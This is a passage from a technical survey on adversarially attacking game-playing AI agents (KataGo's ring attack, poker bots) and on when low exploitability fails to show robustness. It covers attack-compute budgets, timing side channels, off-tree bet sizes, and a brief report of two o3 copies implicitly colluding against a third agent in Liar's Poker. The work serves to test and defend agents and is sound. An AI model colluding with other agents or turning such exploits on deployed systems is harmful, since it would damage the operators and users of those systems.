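People who know how to defend against one form of the ring attack can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo learned the defence to each form separately. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing and that finding new attacks is the bottleneck. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 days of computing on one graphics processor, 18 times the 282 days for the repairs. If attacks took less computing to find, a developer could train against many more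 of them.

Other areas of machine learning have a similar record. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which new attacks defeat defences built against specific earlier ones.

Training a language model and its attacker together has produced better results, but it hasn't stopped every attack. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), joint training reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable harmful prompts from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. A third method, outside the defence's main focus on readable prompts, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. All three methods adapted their attacks to the repaired model, so this is a stronger test than replaying old prompts.

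### Why an exact attacker may repair more

CFR-BR trains the learner against an exact best response, which takes account of every weakness in the learner's current strategy, so nobody has to discover new forms of attack first. The learner's regrets accumulate over all the earlier attacks. If fixing one flaw creates another, the best response in the next iteration exploits the new one.

The Go attackers offered no such guarantee. Tseng and colleagues think the attackers from rounds five, six and eight stopped improving too soon. These attackers did badly against the agents they had trained against, yet the ninth attacker beat those agents and every other earlier version of the agent. The repairs in rounds six, seven and nine therefore used poor attacks for training.

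The advantage of an exact attacker shrinks as games grow. In limit hold'em, CFR-BR already depends on sampling and on a shortcut for the early rounds. In Go or full no-limit poker, a developer must train an approximate best response and loses the guarantee. The learner's abstraction also limits how far exploitability can fall. With 10 buckets, further computation barely reduced it below 93 mbb/h, even though the opponent was still finding ways to win.

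CFR-BR also builds a new strategy from scratch. Repairing an existing neural network would require retraining it against the attackers, and the proof doesn't cover retraining. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might automatically find strategies like the ring attack and train the agent to resist them, but they did not test this.

### Publishing an attack

A computed attacker is a working attack on the agent. The 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* acknowledges that people could use its method to exploit game-playing bots or automated trading strategies, but notes that developers could also use it to find and fix the same weaknesses. It concludes that publishing the algorithm is not particularly risky, because agents that face uncontrolled opponents should be robust anyway.

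Wang and colleagues helped repair KataGo by publishing their code and many game records, giving Wu records to train it on, and letting the public play against their attacker for a month. Online players found other forms of the ring attack, and Wu added those positions to the training data too. Tseng and colleagues also told Wu about the two-stone trick, and he added positions from it in February 2024, about four months before their paper appeared.

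But publishing the attack also let people use it against other Go programs. Wang and colleagues warn that somebody could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one, and that similar failures in financial trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

Software developers often ask researchers to delay publishing a flaw until a patch is ready. Delaying works for a flaw like KataGo's early passing, which a single rule removed. It helps less with the ring attack, because KataGo still lost more than half its games to a new attacker after about 17 months of training on known positions. If a system's failure could hurt people, its developer would need to limit its use or add other safeguards while the weakness remained.

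## When does low exploitability fail to show that an agent is robust?

Exploitability is an agent's average loss to a perfect attacker in one model of a two-player zero-sum game. Each part of that definition can mislead a tester who wants to predict how the agent will perform outside the test.

### How hard the worst case is to find

Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, point out that exploitability measures how bad the worst case is, not how easily an opponent can find it. In limit hold'em, a player that always raises is almost five times as exploitable as one that always folds. But an opponent has to make the right decisions with every hand to win the maximum from the player that always raises, whereas any opponent that doesn't fold first wins the maximum from the one that always folds.

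Davis and colleagues cite an experiment by Kevin Waugh, who played a pool of Leduc poker strategies against each other. Waugh ranked them by average winnings, and also by repeatedly removing the strategy with the worst average until one remained. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 for the first method and 0.30 for the second. Exploitability and rank were similarly mismatched in the 2010 poker competition. These results show that exploitability predicts match results poorly, at least among programs that aren't trying to exploit each other, but not that it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could win.

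Waugh also tried a measure called domination value, the most a strategy can lose to an opponent that plays an equilibrium. *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) reports that its correlations with the two rankings were 0.84 and 0.87. But computing it is at least as hard as solving the game, and it misses weaknesses that equilibrium players don't exploit. The Kuhn poker agent that folds every queen has a domination value of zero in that seat, because every equilibrium opponent wins exactly the game value from it.

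Davis and colleagues propose testing a strategy against several attackers of increasing strength. A response function $f$ takes the agent's policy $\sigma_1$ and returns an attacker, and the agent's score is

$$v_f(\sigma_1) = u_1(\sigma_1, f(\sigma_1))$$

They call $f$ a "pretty-good response" if the attacker never does better by responding to the wrong policy:

$$u_2(\sigma_1, f(\sigma_1)) \ge u_2(\sigma_1, f(\sigma_1')) \quad \text{for every } \sigma_1'$$

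This is the same as choosing the best attack from a fixed list. The test is an ordinary match if the list has one entry, and it measures exploitability if the list includes every possible strategy. For any list in between, the score is the agent's lowest average payoff against an opponent that uses $f$, even if that opponent has misjudged the agent's policy.

Davis used this method to compare two limit hold'em strategies, one from plain CFR and one from CFR-BR, which trains against a best response. Each attacker was a best response within its own simplified version of the game. The CFR-BR strategy lost much less to a perfect attacker. But when the attacker's simplified game was only about twice as large as the one used for training, the CFR-BR strategy lost more than the plain CFR strategy, and the gap grew as the attackers became weaker. So the better choice depends on how strong an attacker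 the agent is likely to meet.

A developer can also train an agent to do well on such a test. In the algorithm CFR-$f$, the learner updates its policy with CFR, and on each iteration the opponent plays $f(\sigma_1^t)$, its response to the learner's current policy. CFR-BR is the special case in which $f$ is a best response. If $f$ is a pretty-good response and the learner's average regret is $e$, the average policy $\bar\sigma_1$ scores within $e$ of the best possible policy $\sigma_1^*$:

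$$v_f(\sigma_1^*) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_1(\sigma_1^*, f(\sigma_1^t)) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_1(\sigma_1^t, f(\sigma_1^t)) + e \le v_f(\bar\sigma_1) + e$$

The first step holds because the response aimed at $\sigma_1^*$ hurts it at least as much as responses aimed at other policies do. The second uses the definition of regret. The third replaces each response with $f(\bar\sigma_1)$, which can only help the learner because $f(\sigma_1^t)$ is the most damaging response to $\sigma_1^t$.

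In Leduc poker, Davis and colleagues trained policies against attackers that learned by tree search from a limited number of sample games. These policies did better than a near-equilibrium policy against attackers with the same number of samples or fewer. But they were highly exploitable, and attackers with many more samples could beat them.

Davis then tried a simplified version of Texas hold'em, with an attacker that built a model of the learner from 10,000 hands. The trained policy eventually did better against this attacker than a near-equilibrium policy did. However, a perfect attacker within the simplified game could win more than 1,000 mbb/h from the trained policy, while a player that always folds loses only 750. When Davis trained a policy against an attacker that used 100,000 hands, it did worse against that attacker than the near-equilibrium policy did.

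A policy like this is safe only while attackers have limited data, because anyone who can download the agent can keep sampling until the attack works. Testing only against weak or fixed opponents can give high scores to brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives this as a reason for computing exact exploitability.

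A tester can also report how much training an attacker needs, as *Approximate Exploitability* suggests. For Go, Tseng and colleagues define this as the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the agent in a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent. Nobody can try every training method, so a test gives only an upper limit on the computation needed. Against the version of KataGo that they repaired nine times, set to search 512 positions per move, one attacker won 81% of games after 1,401 GPU-days of training, and another won 91% after 2,434.

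The attacker's type of access also matters. If an agent's weights are public, an attacker can copy them and win half the games against it without any training.

### A small loss from a weak search

In a large game, the measured loss depends on the attacker as well as the agent. Slumbot's results, for instance, varied several-fold with the attacker's settings. Davis describes a limit hold'em strategy that is known to lose 282 mbb/h to a perfect opponent. A tree-search attacker trained against it for more than 50 minutes, playing more than 50 million practice games, and still lost by 41 mbb/h. A different attacker, which computed a best response to a simplified model of the strategy, was winning after less than a minute and fewer than 100,000 practice hands.

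An attacker that works well on one agent may do badly on another. Local best response found about 65% of the possible loss against a random hold'em player. In the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, it won 99% of the maximum against a player that always calls, while the trained attacker won only 69%. A tester who used only one of these attackers could have missed about a third of the loss.

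Testers can reduce this risk by using several different attackers and by planting a flaw of known size in a copy of the agent to see whether the search finds it. The planted flaw should be about as rare as the flaws they hope to rule out, since almost any search will detect an obvious one, such as always folding.

Only an upper bound on an agent's loss can show that the loss is small. An exact best response provides one, but is rarely feasible to compute in large games. For security games, Lanier and colleagues derive upper bounds that are four to six times tighter than the standard one, but these cover only attacks already in the pool.

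### Games where almost every agent gets the worst score

Exploitability is least informative in games like chess, where nothing is hidden and there are no dice or cards. If the agent never randomises, the same moves by the attacker always lead to the same result. The agent's worst case is therefore exactly a win, a draw or a loss. If perfect play leads to a draw and a win counts as 1, the agent's exploitability in each seat is either 0 or 1.

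A single winning line for the opponent is enough to make exploitability 1, so a strong program with one obscure weakness gets the same score as a program that always resigns. A developer could fix 99 of 100 losing lines without changing the score.

The time an attacker needs to train can still distinguish such agents. In the 2020 Go experiments, the attacker eventually learned to beat AlphaZero at every search setting, but took significantly longer when AlphaZero searched more. Tseng and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly an agent's results improve with more computing time. One attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it searched 65,536. Against the May 2024 version, another attacker's win rate fell only from 75% to 56%. More search is therefore a weaker defence against the second attack.

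Another measure they propose compares the agent with people. An agent is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. The person doesn't need to notice the danger, because an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. By this standard, losing to a line no human could have answered is less serious than losing to one an amateur would stop. None of the defended versions of KataGo met this standard. An amateur can defend against the attacks in the study almost every time, usually by capturing the attacker's small group of stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

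### Actions and signals missing from the model

An exact exploitability result applies only to the game the tester wrote down. Leaving an action out of that game can matter a lot, as it does for poker programs that plan for only a few bet sizes.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a program's strategy covers only bets of 100 and 1,000. To make bluffing unprofitable, it calls the smaller bet half the time and the larger bet one time in 11. It treats any other bet as whichever of those two sizes is nearer. The table shows what an attacker gains on average with a bluff, which always loses if called, and with a hand that always wins.

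| Attacker's bet | Chance of a call | Gain with a bluff | Gain with a winning hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 0 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1/11 | 0 | 191 |
| 540, treated as 100 | 1/2 | −220 | 370 |
| 560, treated as 1,000 | 1/11 | 40 | 151 |

If the test includes only the two planned sizes, bluffing gains nothing and a winning hand gains at most 191. An attacker who can choose any size bets 540 with winning hands and 560 with bluffs, and does much better with both.

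Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, show that choosing the nearest size can make a program very exploitable. They instead choose between the known sizes at random, with probabilities that depend on each size's similarity to the real bet. If the probabilities in the example change in proportion to distance, the program calls 30% of the time when the bet is 540. A winning hand then gains 262 instead of 370, and a bluff of 560 loses 92 instead of gaining 40. This is a large improvement, but 262 is still more than the attacker could win with a planned size. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found that the existing methods were highly exploitable.

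A model of the game can also leave out information that reaches the attacker. Suppose an agent plays an exact equilibrium policy as second player in Kuhn poker, but takes longer to bet with a jack than with a king. Its exploitability is zero in a model that omits timing. An attacker who times the bets can check a queen, then call a slow bet and fold to a quick one. This raises the average value of a queen from −1/3 to +1/6 of a chip. The attacker holds a queen in a third of hands, so it gains a sixth of a chip per hand overall, as much as it could gain from the agent that folds every queen.

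A developer can fix that leak by making every reply take the same time. But *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) shows that if the players have a clock, some games leak information however the organiser times the moves. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players, A and B, moves first, and neither may know the result. If the times are fixed, each player must move at the same time after heads as after tails, or the clock would reveal the toss. But A must move before B if the coin lands heads and later than B if it lands tails, so no fixed times can work. Random delays can weaken the evidence, but the players still learn something.

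The model therefore needs to include whatever the attacker can observe through the real interface, such as response times, message lengths and error messages. A tester can look for signals missing from the model by recording what the interface reveals and checking whether it helps to predict the agent's hidden information. Missing actions are harder to find, because the agent's records contain only what earlier opponents tried. Letting people attack the real system can reveal some of these actions.

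### When the attacker's gain is not the agent's loss

Outside zero-sum games, the most profitable attack may not be the most harmful one. Suppose an attacker can choose between two actions.

| Action | Attacker gains | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 |

A best response picks A, so the test reports a loss of 1, whereas a search for the greatest harm picks B and reports a loss of 10. If both actions gave the attacker 3, a best-response program could report either loss, depending on how it broke the tie.

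A developer who used only the first result might block A. A self-interested attacker would then switch to B, and the agent's loss would rise from 1 to 10. Blocking B instead keeps the loss at 1 for either kind of attacker.

A little malice is enough to change the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker values each unit of harm at $\lambda$ units of its own gain. Then A is worth $3 + \lambda$ and B is worth $2 + 10\lambda$, so the attacker prefers B whenever $\lambda$ is above 1/9.

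A tester should therefore run both searches and report the agent's loss from each. The search for harm can overstate the risk when hurting the agent greatly lowers the attacker's own payoff. Reporting how much payoff the attacker gives up lets readers judge whether anyone would use the attack.

### Several opponents

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum result, even if everybody plays an equilibrium.

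Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) worked out an example by hand in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. The deck has four cards, each player antes 1 chip and receives one card, and the betting follows the same pattern as the two-player game. In all the equilibria they describe, the first player checks every hand. The second player can then choose how often to bet with the two lowest cards, adjusting the rest of its play to match. The table shows the players' average results in chips per hand.

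| Second player's bets with each of the two lowest cards | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2/96 | −2/96 | 4/96 |
| A quarter of the time | −3/96 | −2/96 | 5/96 |

Both rows show equilibria, with the same policy for the first player. Yet the second player can make the first player lose 50% more without doing any worse itself, and the third player receives the difference. If the second and third players had privately agreed to share their winnings, they could easily profit this way.

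Players can also do badly by accident. If the second and third players choose policies from different equilibria, the second player may lose 3/96 of a chip per hand instead of 2/96. It can avoid this by betting equally often with its two lowest cards, but the proof that this works assumes the other players keep to the equilibria Szafron and colleagues describe.

Opponents can work together without an agreement. Dewey and colleagues ran a preliminary test of their Liar's Poker agent, Solly, against two copies of OpenAI's o3. Solly lost 3 points per 100 rounds, while the copy that bid just before it won 15 and the other copy lost 12. Solly had won 9 points per 100 hands against o3 in the two-player game. Both copies bid honestly according to their own digits, so each could infer a lot about the other's hand from its bids. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion. Most of the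 winning copy's points came from the other copy, so Solly's losses were small.

In their exploitability tests, Dewey and colleagues trained one attacker while the other opponents kept fixed policies. This method can't find the best joint attack. A tester can look for that attack by treating all the opponents as a single attacker whose payoff is the agent's loss. If the opponents can share their private information throughout the game, this is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, and the exact methods apply.

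If the attackers can agree on a plan beforehand but can't share cards during play, the combined attacker effectively forgets one player's cards whenever the other has to act. This breaks the assumption of perfect recall, and Davis and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm exists for computing a best response in such games. The version with shared cards still gives an upper bound on how much the attackers can exploit the agent, because they could ignore the extra information.

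A platform that hosts many agents may also want to know which of them are working together. *Deviate or Not* (2024) describes a method in which the platform has the agents play a series of specially designed games, recommends a strategy to each agent, and checks for deviations. Coalition members may gain from a deviation that wouldn't benefit an agent acting alone. If the platform learns only whether any agent would deviate, the number of games it needs grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ agents. It needs far fewer if it can see which agents deviate. The method relies on coalition members acting in their joint interest, so it might not detect accidental cooperation like that of the two o3 copies.

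### Rare disasters

Exploitability is an average over many games, so an attack that usually fails but occasionally causes a very large loss can have a lower score than one that steadily wins small amounts. Suppose one attack makes an agent lose 1 unit in every game, and another makes it lose 900 units in one game in 1,000 and nothing in the others. The second attack has the lower score because the agent loses an average of only 0.9 units per game.

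| Measure of the agent's loss | Steady attack | Rare attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average per game | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average over the worst 1% of games | 1 | 90 |
| Chance of losing 100 or more in a game | 0 | 0.1% |

A best response uses the steady attack, so an ordinary test reports a loss of 1 and misses the rare attack. A search that maximises the average loss over the worst 1% of games finds the rare attack instead. Morrill and colleagues used this measure to choose test cases for racing agents. A tail measure can therefore change both the attack the test finds and the loss it reports.

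Backward induction and CFR can also maximise the chance of a large loss. The tester sets a threshold, then changes the payoff at each ending of the game to 1 if the agent's loss reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's average payoff is then the probability of a large loss, which either algorithm can maximise as usual. The result depends on the threshold. If it were 1,000 units, neither attack in the example would cause a large enough loss to count.

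Rare losses also take more games to measure. In 100 games of the rare attack, there is a 90% chance that the agent loses nothing. It takes about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large loss.

Averaging over situations can hide problems in the same way. *RSD-Poker* (2026), an audit that compares scores at a fixed set of poker situations, separates the average change from the number of situations where the change falls below a safety threshold. With a threshold of −3, changes of +5, +5 and −10 average zero but include a serious failure, while three changes of −1 have a worse average but include no failures. Neither figure measures exploitability, which requires a search over the opponent's strategies in the whole game.

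### What a test report should state

A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret a measured loss. The table lists them for the test in which Dewey and colleagues trained attackers against Solly in the two-player game.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Game model | Two-player Liar's Poker with three digits each, chosen from 1 to 3. Players can rebid once, and each hand is worth 1 unit |
| Access | The attacker plays against a frozen copy of Solly and can't see its action probabilities |
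| Attacker's budget | One deep Q-network for each seat, trained for 1 million steps |
| Achieved loss | 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18 |
| Not searched | Longer training, attackers that search ahead or read Solly's policy, and signals such as response time |

The game model should specify the payoffs, whether the attacker was trying to make a profit or cause harm, and, if the agent could face several opponents, what those opponents can share. The budget should include failed attempts and the training of any network the attacker started from, because leaving them out would understate the resources the attack needed.

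The confidence interval accounts only for chance in the games played by the attacker that was tested. When KataGo's May 2023 version won all 50 games against the original ring attacker, the 95% interval for that attacker's win rate was 0 to about 7%. The retrained attacker's win rate was 47%, far above that range. A report on those 50 games would have needed to state that retrained attackers had not been tested.
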